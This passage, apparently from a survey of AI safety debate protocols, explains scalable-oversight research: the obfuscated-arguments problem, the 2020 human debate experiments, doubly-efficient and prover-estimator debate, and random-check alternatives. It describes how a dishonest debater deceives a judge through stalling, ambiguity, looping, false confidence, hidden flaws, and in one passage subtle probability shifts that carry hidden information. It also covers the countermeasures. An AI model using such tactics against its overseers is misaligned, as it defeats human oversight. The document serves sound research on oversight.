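One cause is stalling. Suppose the dishonest side reveals that a bridge has a missing bolt, and the honest side must use a turn to show that another bolt carries the load. The judge's view is then the same as before, but the honest side has one turn fewer for its main argument. Kovařík and Carey also construct cases where a single distraction takes several turns to explain away. They suggest that organisers could check whether swapping the order of the speakers changes the result much. If it does, the debate is probably not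 tracking the truth.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) drops the assumption that debaters know each other's evidence. In one scenario, a politician asks two economists whether past increases in the minimum wage helped productivity. One economist has 32 historical examples and the other has 8, but the politician can check only 4 from each, and both can easily find 4.

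The politician can still discover who has more examples. If each economist may cite only one, the politician can first publish a random ranking of all possible examples and promise to side with whoever cites the highest. An economist with 32 examples then beats an opponent with eight 80 per cent of the time. If each economist instead cites four examples and the politician ranks every possible group of four, the first economist has 35,960 groups to choose from and the opponent has 70, so the opponent wins only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the economists know each other's examples, a more complicated rule reduces the opponent's chance to below 0.01 per cent.

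This rewards having a lot of evidence without making anyone listen to it all, so it works only if the correct side has more true examples. A dishonest side that could find hundreds of accurate but misleading examples would win. The rule is also hard to use, since the politician would have to rank nearly 65 million groups of four. In general, even deciding whether a rule without mistakes exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

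*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) limits what the debaters know even further. They know only the range of verifiers they might face, not the correct answer or exactly how the verifier will judge their arguments.

In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025), audience members can pay to check a speaker's information before acting on it. Cheaper checks sometimes lead the speaker to disclose more, but they can also lead to less disclosure and leave the audience worse off.

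Even the rule that made no mistakes can fail if the opponent has to pay for evidence. Suppose Alice names three days, and Bob knows that one is false but not which. Each report costs him $100, and winning is worth $150. Finding the false one would take two reports on average, or $200. Giving up after one or two reports would also lose him money on average, so his best choice is to say nothing and let Alice win. Bob at least knows what it would take to find the flaw, which the human debaters in the 2020 experiments often did not.

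## The 2020 human debate experiments and the obfuscated arguments problem

A team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran the 2020 experiments to test whether debate would work between people arguing in ordinary language. People who knew physics played the AI debaters, and people who didn't played the judge. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one.

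*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first experiments, which they ran in late 2019. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after reading for at most ten minutes.

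In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The judges were workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they tended to rush. But the debates still didn't work reliably with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one, so the rules needed fixing too. The team stopped comparing judges' accuracy statistically. Instead, after each round of debates, they looked for the tactic that had let the dishonest side win and changed the rules to stop it. This was faster but produced few quantitative results.

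The team also became stricter about who took part. According to Barnes and Christiano, judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to debate against trained honest debaters.

### Evasion and structured claims

In free-text debates, dishonest debaters often won by refusing to commit to a clear position. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side pretended not to understand and asked its own question. Judges found it hard to track which objections the debaters had answered.

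The team therefore made debaters state their arguments as separate claims. In the version Barnes and colleagues describe, each debater supports a position with two to four claims. The position and claims together can't exceed 250 characters (roughly 40 words). Each debater then has another 250 characters to object to the other's argument. The opponent can concede or challenge each objection, and the next round is about one of the challenged objections. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Both sides write at the same time, so neither gets to frame the question first.

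The team told judges to assume that exactly one debater was perfectly honest, so one proven lie was enough to lose. Checking for a single lie is easier for a judge than weighing two long arguments about physics.

The character limit stops a debater from making 24 claims at once, but it doesn't determine which objection to pursue, and the judge is badly placed to choose. Barnes said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021) that a listener who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake has no idea which accusation to follow up. The debaters often do know, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

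### Misleading implications and the meta-question

A debater can also mislead the judge with true claims. Suppose the dishonest side says that part of the ice cube is above the water, and that this part will melt into water. Both claims are true, but they don't show that the water level will rise, because ice shrinks as it melts. If the honest side can challenge only individual claims, it has no false claim to challenge.

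Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a meta-question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters said in that round. The honest debater can choose this question for the next round and explain why the claims don't support the conclusion.

The researchers also stopped asking whether claims were true, because some claims, such as "The king of France is bald", are hard to classify as true or false (France has no king). Instead, debaters proposed competing answers to a question, and the judge decided which was better.

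### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Short claims are often ambiguous, and a dishonest debater can change their meaning later. In one argument about a floating iceberg with air inside it, a debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub.

Suppose the iceberg weighs 900 grams and so displaces 900 millilitres of water, including 100 millilitres displaced by air below the waterline. After the air escapes and water fills the space, the ice alone displaces 900 millilitres instead of 800. So "its displacement increases" is true if "its" refers only to the ice, but no water spills because the total displacement hasn't changed. If "its" refers to the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest side can use whichever meaning suits the part of the argument under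 attack. Explaining the trick takes many words, and the honest side has only about 40.

The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. According to Filan's interview with her, this was hopeless because nobody can anticipate every question an opponent might ask.

The team's solution was cross-examination. The computer saves a copy of an AI debater as soon as it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of what happened afterwards, so it can't fit its answer to the later arguments. If it says that displacement refers only to the ice, the honest side attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says that the air counts too, the honest side attacks the claim that displacement increases.

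A copy might also answer at random, but the opponent can ask several fresh copies the same question. If each copy picks one of the two meanings with equal probability, the chance that ten copies all agree is about 0.2 per cent. When two copies disagree, the opponent can show the judge their contradictory answers. The judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

Cross-examination is a large improvement in theory. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the 2018 protocol can settle questions in PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose "yes" answers may need exponentially long proofs. It does this by in effect committing a debater to an enormous argument that they never have to write down.

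Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human experiments needed substitutes. One was backtracking. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters returned to the original statement, settled its meaning and replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could backtrack forever. Another substitute was to ask a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but the human debates didn't test it in the form an AI system would use.

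### Looping and recursion payments

The debaters also needed a way to choose the subject of the next round. If a coin toss decides who chooses, the dishonest side can return to the same question every time it wins the toss, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge can settle. This is a kind of flooding by volume that uses up rounds instead of speaking time.

A limit on the number of rounds would end the debate, but the dishonest side could then force a draw by wasting rounds. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

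The team instead introduced recursion payments. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater chooses. If both would, one of them is picked at random to choose.

Suppose winning is worth 20 points more than losing, and each choice a debater makes lowers its score by 1 point. An honest debater who knows of a flaw six levels down can give up 6 points to reach it and win, ending up 14 points better off than if it had made no choices and lost. A dishonest debater who diverts the debate 24 times gives up 24 points, more than winning is worth. The diversions also don't bring it closer to winning, because the honest side's argument has no real flaw to find.

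Charging a debater for each extra round it uses is a more direct defence against volume than a clock, which gives the same amount of time to a debater who exposes a mistake and one who wastes time. In policy debate, a team can raise ten arguments and later abandon the nine that failed. Under the payment rule, a debater that did this couldn't recover what it spent on those nine.

The deduction does affect honest debaters. If it were 4 points a level instead of 1, the honest side would lose 24 points reaching the flaw and would do better to give up. But the deduction can be small, because a path down an argument tree is short. At 1 point a level, an honest debater can profitably go down 19 levels, and a tree that splits in two at each level has 524,288 statements at that depth.

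The honest side must also know which part of the argument to follow at each split. If it had to guess, it would almost never reach a single false statement, and paying even 1 point wouldn't be worthwhile. Barnes and Christiano don't compare debates with and without payments, so the case for payments rests on this reasoning about incentives rather than on a measured effect.

### Overconfidence and scoring rules

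An honest debater is sometimes uncertain, and a dishonest one can take advantage of that by claiming to be sure. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest side says so while the dishonest side says 99.99 per cent. If the winner is whichever side gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest side wins 98 times out of 100, and training on such verdicts would teach models to exaggerate their confidence.

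The remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters their best average score when they state the probabilities they actually believe. The team used a logarithmic rule. If the dishonest side gave probability *d* to the correct result and the honest side gave it *h*, the dishonest side's advantage is:

ln(d / h)

When the claim is true, the dishonest side gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points. When it is false, the dishonest side loses about 5.3 points, because it gave that result a probability of only 0.0001 and the honest side gave it 0.02. Over 100 such claims, 98 of them true, the dishonest side gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6. The team therefore proposed training debaters to maximise their average score instead of their number of wins.

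Another rule deals with doubts that depend on each other. Suppose the honest side knows that either A or B is false, but not which. If it gives each a 50 per cent chance of being true, it seems to accept that both might be true. The rules let it say instead that A has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that B must be false if A is true. This describes the honest side's knowledge accurately, but it doesn't identify the false claim.

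### A flaw that neither debater can find

These rules left one problem unsolved. One example came up in a debate about water squirting from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. She was sure that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from each pipe, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly certain this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

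Barnes and Christiano later called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones.

In their simplest illustration, the debaters must say whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. RSA-2048 is a factoring challenge number, a 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody had publicly factored it by 1 December 2026, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

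The honest side can prove that RSA-2048 isn't prime without finding its factors. If a number *n* greater than 2 is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, 2^14 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime. This calculation doesn't reveal the factors, 3 and 5. A computer can apply such a test to RSA-2048 almost instantly. The honest side presents the result with a proof that the test is reliable. That proof consists of a lemma and an argument that the lemma is enough.

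The dishonest side picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false. (For the example to work, both claims have to be restricted to numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. One of its two prime factors is below the square root and the other is above it, so without this restriction the honest side could always identify a false claim.)

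The honest side now has to choose which claim to dispute, and the dishonest side will split that claim into two smaller ranges. If the honest side could always choose correctly, about a thousand splits would lead it to a factor of RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to find in a reasonable time. So it can only guess, and after one wrong guess the dishonest side is defending a true claim.

None of the earlier remedies helps. The dishonest side's claims are precise, so cross-examination finds no contradiction. The honest side could accept a penalty to choose the next range, but it doesn't know which to choose. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the theory of debate, explains that the same problem affects recursion in general, because a debater who can't tell which step is wrong has to check them all and so loses the advantage of following a single path.

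The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's complaint and say that the proof about the primality test contains a mistake, but that they don't know where. The judge then sees two similar disputes. In each, one debater defends a complicated argument and the other says it must be wrong somewhere.

Checking a few steps barely helps. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, and the dishonest one has a single false step. A judge who checks 20 random steps of the dishonest argument will find nothing wrong 98 per cent of the time. If the judge started out thinking an argument was as likely to be honest as dishonest, finding 20 correct steps should raise the probability that it is honest only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. A judge who could check nearly all the steps wouldn't need the debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that both sides could instead write out their whole proofs, and a model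 trained to imitate a human judge could check every line.

### Whether judges could recognise these arguments

One objection is that the judge could tell the two arguments about RSA-2048 apart. The proof that the primality test works is fairly short, and a mistake in it would be much easier to find than the factors of a 617-digit number. If a capable opponent can't find a mistake, the proof is probably correct. But failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. The judge could therefore trust the honest side's proof and reject arguments that depend on searching a huge range.

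Barnes and Christiano accept this, but reply that the physics arguments were harder to tell apart. As far as they could tell, someone could construct a misleading argument of this kind for every physics question they studied. Each step looked like something an honest debater might say, and it was unclear at the early branches which half contained the mistake. They also note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

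An expert may still sense that something is wrong. Barnes told Filan that some mechanics arguments looked "a bit fishy" to her, because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. But she would have no such sense in quantum physics. A reader of the 2020 post suggested debating whether an argument is suspicious, but the expert's only reason may be that similar approaches have failed before. A judge who hasn't worked through the same problems can't check that.

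The evidence that these arguments are hard to recognise is qualitative. The researchers published example argument trees and transcripts, but did not report how often dishonest debaters won with such arguments or how often independent experts failed to find the flaw. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried, the reply was "Not systematically". Barnes also told Filan that the team had mostly constructed the arguments and judged them by eye, and that it hadn't established the problem firmly enough that others had to believe it.

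The experiments show that the problem can arise in ordinary language as well as in cryptography, but they don't show how often it would arise with AI systems. Models might be better than people at building obfuscated arguments, but also better at finding their flaws. The honest human debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain. Barnes and Christiano were less sure that the tactic mattered in free-text debates, because dishonest debaters already had easier tactics.

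### Why the judge can't distrust every long argument

Rejecting any long argument that depends on many steps would keep a judge from being fooled, so the rule would be sound, but it would sacrifice completeness because honest arguments can also take this form. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for correct answers to physics questions. One had about 30 nodes (questions with proposed answers) with less than half of the tree expanded. Another had more than 20 when only one branch had reached a point the judge could settle.

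Honest debaters can't always shorten their arguments. A physicist may reach an answer quickly with a trick or an intuition, but must justify it to someone who doesn't know the trick or share the intuition. Barnes and Christiano thought people could be justifiably 90 per cent confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

The disagreements at the bottom of the honest tree were also very small. In the largest, one debater was about 100 per cent sure of an answer and the other was 96 per cent sure. Small doubts matter because they accumulate. If a conclusion needs 30 independent steps and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 74 per cent. At 96 per cent a step, it falls to 29 per cent. A dishonest debater can therefore undermine a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about every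 step, without naming a mistake.

The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident of a single physics claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano considered this "probably unreasonable" for the judges they had in mind. In the iceberg tree, they thought the honest debater would probably lose if the debate ended at one particular node, because the debater hadn't considered which Wikipedia quotations were available to support it. The debater would have had to go back and reorganise that part of the argument.

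### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if the debaters could find a flaw, if one existed, by choosing branches at random. This is possible if the argument is small enough to search, or if it is robust, meaning its conclusion can be false only when many of its steps are false.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 statements at the bottom. If the conclusion is wrong because of a single false statement, a random path will reach that statement about once in a thousand debates. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least 300 statements are false, a random path will reach a false one at least 29 per cent of the time. Ten independent attempts will reach one about 97 per cent of the time, so the honest side can win without knowing where the flaws are.

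Efficient debaters can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA. This class contains problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an efficient checker can verify using random choices, with a small chance of error. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE, and the original hope was that debate could verify arguments far too large for anyone to write out.

A commenter suggested that each debater write a complete argument in advance and let the opponent quote from it. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough. For those decisions, researchers would need either a type of argument whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or a way to trust what a model has learned from experience without making it argue for every conclusion.

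Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described avoiding obfuscated arguments as an active research area. Later protocols have tackled the two cases separately. They reduce the work needed to check an argument that a debater can write out in full, and they require larger arguments to withstand small errors.

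## Doubly-efficient debate and the cost of writing out a whole argument

If one debater has to write out every step of an argument, an opponent with similar computing power can check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a protocol on this idea in 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They called it doubly-efficient debate because the honest side does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge does far less.

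"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" treats a task as a list of instructions that a computer could follow, except that some steps require human judgment. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final-exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Much of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a study is clearly flawed takes human judgment.

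### Pointing to one wrong step

Alice follows the instructions and writes down the result of every step. When a step needs human judgment, she predicts what a person would say. Bob then points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and asks a human at most one question. Bob wins if the step is wrong; otherwise, Alice wins.

Suppose Alice's transcript has 1,000 entries and reaches the wrong conclusion. At least one entry must be wrong given the entries before it. Bob can find it by following the same instructions and comparing his results with hers. At the first difference, both of them started from the same earlier entries, so the mistake must be in that entry. If that entry is Alice's prediction that people would find no clear flaw in a certain trial, a human has to assess only that trial. If Alice made no mistakes, Bob has no wrong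 entry to identify.

A few random checks would almost certainly miss a single false entry. Under this protocol, the judge catches it by checking one entry, because Bob has already checked the rest.

If the task takes *T* steps, the honest side needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, where the logarithmic factor comes from keeping track of its place in the transcript. The number of questions for humans doesn't grow with *T*. This guarantee holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, whereas the 2018 protocol could require exponential work from the honest side.

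The debaters' predictions of human judgments don't count as queries. During training, people answer only the question in dispute. After training, nobody consults a human, and the developers trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

If the researcher has no instructions to give, Alice first proposes a plan with a step-by-step justification, and the debate covers both the justification and the plan's execution. The theorem for this version includes the work of checking the plan but not of coming up with it.

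### Why a hidden flaw no longer helps

In a recursive debate, the dishonest side could claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in some enormous range. The new protocol doesn't allow that claim as a single step, because one mechanical operation or one human judgment can't settle it. Alice would have to show that each possible factor up to the square root fails to divide the number, which takes more than 10^308 divisions. If she had enough computing power to write out all the divisions, an equally powerful Bob could redo them and find the false one.

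Flooding by volume doesn't work either, because the instructions determine what Alice has to write and Bob needs to find only one mistake to win. The Gish gallop works because rebutting a claim takes longer than making it, but here checking an entry takes about as much work as producing it.

However, Alice loses if Bob finds any wrong entry, even an honest mistake that does not affect the conclusion. If an honest Alice makes one random error per million steps on average, a million-step transcript has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the honest side follows the instructions perfectly and always knows what a human would say.

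### When human judgments vary

People can give different answers when asked whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to random judgments. Alice now states a probability at each step, such as a 75 per cent chance that a human would call the study flawed. Each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine which answer goes into the transcript. Neither debater can bias the result if the other is honest. Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people that question and compares their answers with her estimate.

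The guarantee becomes weaker. Alice wins at least 60 per cent of the time if she is honest and right, and at most 40 per cent if she is wrong and Bob is honest. Repeating the debate 101 times and accepting the majority result would raise the honest side's chance of winning to about 98 per cent, but would take 101 times as much work.

The number of human answers now depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in human judgments. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number *K*. If no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than *K* × δ.

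Suppose a task passes only if 1,000 separate human judgments all come out as "yes". If people are certain to say yes each time, the task always passes. If the probability of each "yes" falls to 99.9 per cent, the chance that the task passes falls to 37 per cent. A change of 0.1 percentage points moves the result by 63 points, over 600 times as much, so *K* is more than 600. The number of human answers the protocol needs grows with *K*², which is about 400,000 here, so asking a human all 1,000 questions would take far fewer answers. The protocol reduces the number of human answers only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

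Even when *K* is small, the "constant" number of queries can be enormous. The judge in the paper's protocol collects 192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100 answers about the disputed step, which is about 20 million when *K* is 1. That number is sufficient for the proof and may be far more than necessary. Alice's predictions also have to be extremely accurate. When *K* is 1, she loses if her estimate differs from the measured frequency by a sixth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict people.

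They formalised this theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, with slightly different details and constants, so the remaining doubts are about its assumptions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out one of these, that human judgments define what is correct. If three-quarters of people overlook the same statistical error, a debater who predicts this correctly wins, and the error stays in the analysis. It is still an open problem whether debate can cope with a human who is wrong about some questions.

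*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) identifies another problem with the random version. Since the judge has to tolerate small errors, Alice can shift her probabilities slightly and still win. She could use these shifts to convey information unrelated to the question, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A long transcript can therefore influence the judge in ways the rules don't control, even when the verdict is right. The paper's partial remedy is to look for persistent deviations across several rounds, which makes more work for the judge.

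### The price of a complete argument

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use a software example to explain the protocol's main disadvantage. One AI system has written a large change to a program, and another reviews it. In a recursive debate, the reviewer might say that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's live system uses a different version. A human can settle the dispute by looking up the version, and neither debater has had to explain the rest of the program.

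In doubly-efficient debate, the author would first have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. The judge reads very little of this documentation, but the author has to write it and the reviewer has to check it. The 2025 paper calls this "a significant sacrifice".

A recursive debate can be much shorter than the complete argument. Suppose an AI system can justify a conclusion in 1,000 steps that make sense to it but not to people, and each of these takes another 1,000 steps to explain in a form people can check. The complete argument has a million steps, but a recursive debate needs only 2,000 because the debaters expand only the step in dispute. A third level of explanation would raise these figures to a billion and 3,000.

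But an obfuscated argument would cancel this saving, and doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by giving up the shortcut.

In theory, complete arguments may not be impossibly long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reasons that human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, so translating one into the other should lengthen an argument only polynomially. Polynomial growth still allows very long arguments. If translating the AI's version into the human one cubes the number of steps, 10,000 steps become a trillion. The post also considers a model that has learned a quick and reliable rule of thumb from its training data. A justification of the rule that people could check might be as long as the whole dataset.

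An honest debater with that kind of knowledge can be right but unable to take part. Developers could restrict the method to tasks with arguments of a manageable length, but those may not be the tasks where they most need help with supervision.

### A long transcript and a short reading

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. The count excludes any part of the transcript the judge doesn't need to read.

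Their simplest bound applies to a calculation that a circuit can perform. The circuit consists of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. If Alice wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 gives 1, she loses. For a circuit with *s* gates:

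bits read ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3

For a circuit with 2^20 gates, or about a million, the judge reads at most a 20-bit address and three one-bit values. This is 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit to what the judge reads.

The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can reach at most 1,023 different positions across all possible outcomes. If every bit of a million-bit question can matter, the judge therefore has to read about 20 bits. Choosing positions at random could save only about three bits if the judge is to be right at least two-thirds of the time. According to the paper's conclusion, around 20 bits are enough for a million-bit question however complex the problem is, but the theorem doesn't prove this. For a circuit with 2^40 gates, for example, its bound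 is 43 bits.

The main theorem extends the result to every problem that a debate of polynomial length can settle. Alice also writes out the judge's reasoning, and Bob looks for a mistake in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they limit how much the judge must read but not how much the opponent must search. That makes little difference for a circuit with a million gates, because Bob can recalculate them all. But the main theorem also covers problems that may take exponentially many steps to solve. A judge could settle the dispute about RSA-2048 with very little reading if Bob knew the factors, but Bob has no way to find them in practice. The paper leaves open whether the judge's reading can stay this short when debaters have limited computing power.

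Checking a bit also takes much less work than making a human judgment. Anyone can check an AND gate, but checking one entry in the caffeine review might mean reading an entire study.

### Random checks without an opponent

Both protocols rely on Bob to look for mistakes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which argues for the truth. If both systems benefit from the same wrong answer, Bob may say nothing. Their alternative uses only Alice, and the judge looks for errors with random checks.

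This can't work for every task. If the conclusion depends on all of a million human judgments, no protocol with a single AI system can, in general, spare the judge from checking nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore require one of two conditions.

The first is robustness, meaning that the conclusion stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgments change. Suppose the conclusion is the majority view among 1,000 judgments, and only 300 are really "yes". To claim a "yes" majority, Alice has to report at least 501, so at least 201 of her answers must be false. Ten random checks miss all the false answers about 11 per cent of the time, and 30 checks miss them about 0.1 per cent of the time. The same 30 checks would be enough for a million judgments with the same proportions.

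Alice must not be able to change her answers once she knows which ones the judge will check. In the most efficient version, she first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list of answers, which would expose any later change. She then uses an existing cryptographic method to prove that the answers on the list lead to her conclusion. After receiving the proof, the judge chooses entries at random and checks them against human judgment. If the conclusion can withstand changes to a fraction ε of the answers, the judge checks 2/ε answers, however long the list is. When ε is 1 per cent, the judge checks 200.

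Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust if several people answered each question and the majority decided. Majority voting doesn't help when every part of the work has to be right. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and a single bad one makes it unacceptable. Asking 101 people about each clause produces 101,000 answers, but changing 51 of them can reverse the verdict on one clause, and with it the verdict on the contract. The judge would need about 4,000 checks, while one person could check every clause in 1,000. An opponent such as Bob is much more useful here, because he can go through the contract and point to the bad clause.

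The second condition is that the judgments all lie on a polynomial of low degree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the correct polynomial has degree 1,000 and covers a billion points, and Alice commits to a different polynomial of the same degree, the judge can expose her at least 99.9999 per cent of the time by checking one random point. This works even if a single wrong judgment would change the conclusion.

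However, the judge must be able to query any point on the polynomial, including points that don't correspond to a real question. Mathematicians know how to convert a database into this form, but it is hard to see how to do the same for human judgment, since nobody can give an opinion on a point between two questions about a contract.

The most efficient of these protocols also fail if Alice can break the cryptography. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) doubt that relying on unproven assumptions is wise now that AI is scrutinizing them more closely. Their version for robust tasks needs no cryptography. The judge saves Alice's state once she has worked out her answers and restores it before each question, so she can't adapt her answer to one question to fit the others. Saved copies serve a similar purpose in cross-examination. This works only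 if the judge controls the computer and Alice has no outside memory that survives the reset.

Guan and colleagues tested how much work this takes, using an image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The task was to take a majority vote of its guesses on many random six-pixel views of the same image. With 67 million views, the judge needed a median of only 80 queries to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion. Alice's work took about 60 times as long as computing the answer alone. The researchers ran only honest provers and chose images where the vote was fairly one-sided, so reversing the result typically meant changing about 30 per cent of the answers. If changing 0.1 per cent had been enough, the judge would have needed about 28,000 queries for the same certainty.

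## Prover-estimator debate and the use of probabilities against hidden flaws

A programmer reviewing a long function may be sure that it contains a bug without knowing where. Under the single-path rule, the reviewer has to choose one part to dispute and will probably choose a correct one. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the reviewer only has to estimate how likely each part is to be wrong. The main theorem in their first version was wrong, and a corrected version with three more authors appeared in July 2026.

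### What the debaters do

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice first says whether a claim is true or false, and Bob gives the probability that it is true. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they are connected, for example that exactly one of them is false.
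4. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, and Bob's probability for it carries over to the next round.

After the last split, a human judges the claim that Alice picked.

To score a round, a computer draws an answer to each subclaim at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether those answers support the current claim. It then compares the result with the probability Bob gave that claim earlier. If Alice had called his figure too low, and his new estimates make the claim more likely than he first said, she gains in proportion to the difference. If she named the wrong direction, she loses by the same rule, and if she said "about right", she scores zero. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

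A difficult subclaim therefore earns Alice nothing by itself. She gains only if she can tell which way Bob is wrong.

### Rewards that grow with each round

Suppose Alice makes a true claim and splits it into four subclaims, all of which have to be true. She then splits one of those into four more, and a human judges one of the smallest claims. Bob estimates the probability that a claim is true, and his first estimate is worth 1 point. The computer draws "true" or "false" using his probability, and Alice gets the point if the draw matches her answer. The stakes quadruple at each later stage.

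If Bob says the claim is certainly true, Alice gets her point and nothing more. If he lies and says it is only 20 per cent likely, Alice gets an average of 0.2 points for the first estimate, and she calls his figure too low.

Bob can avoid an immediate loss by keeping his next estimates consistent with the lie. He says there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the four subclaims is false, 20 per cent for each. When Alice pursues one of them, he divides that 20 per cent among the next four claims, giving each a 5 per cent chance of being false. But the human then finds that one of these claims is true, and Bob had given it only a 95 per cent chance.

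| Stage | Points at stake | Bob's error in each new estimate | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First split | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second split | 16 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Human judgment | 64 | – | 3.2 |

Alice ends with 3.4 points instead of 1. Bob couldn't have lost less by telling the truth sooner. He would have lost 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points by giving correct estimates after the first split, and 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 points by giving them after the second. Each split lets him make his error four times smaller but also makes the stakes four times larger.

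### One false subclaim among five

Now suppose Alice's original claim is false. She splits it into five subclaims that must all be true for it to hold, and the stakes grow fivefold at each stage. Exactly one subclaim is false, but neither debater can tell which, as in the dispute over the factors of RSA-2048.

Bob gives the original claim a probability of zero, so Alice doesn't get the first point. He then says that exactly one of the five subclaims is false and gives each a 1/5 chance of being the false one. This agrees with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the split.

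Whichever subclaim she pursues, Bob has said it is 80 per cent likely to be true. If a human judged it immediately and Alice had called that figure too low, she would gain 0.2 of the stake four times in five and lose 0.8 of it the other time:

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

Calling it too high would also average zero.

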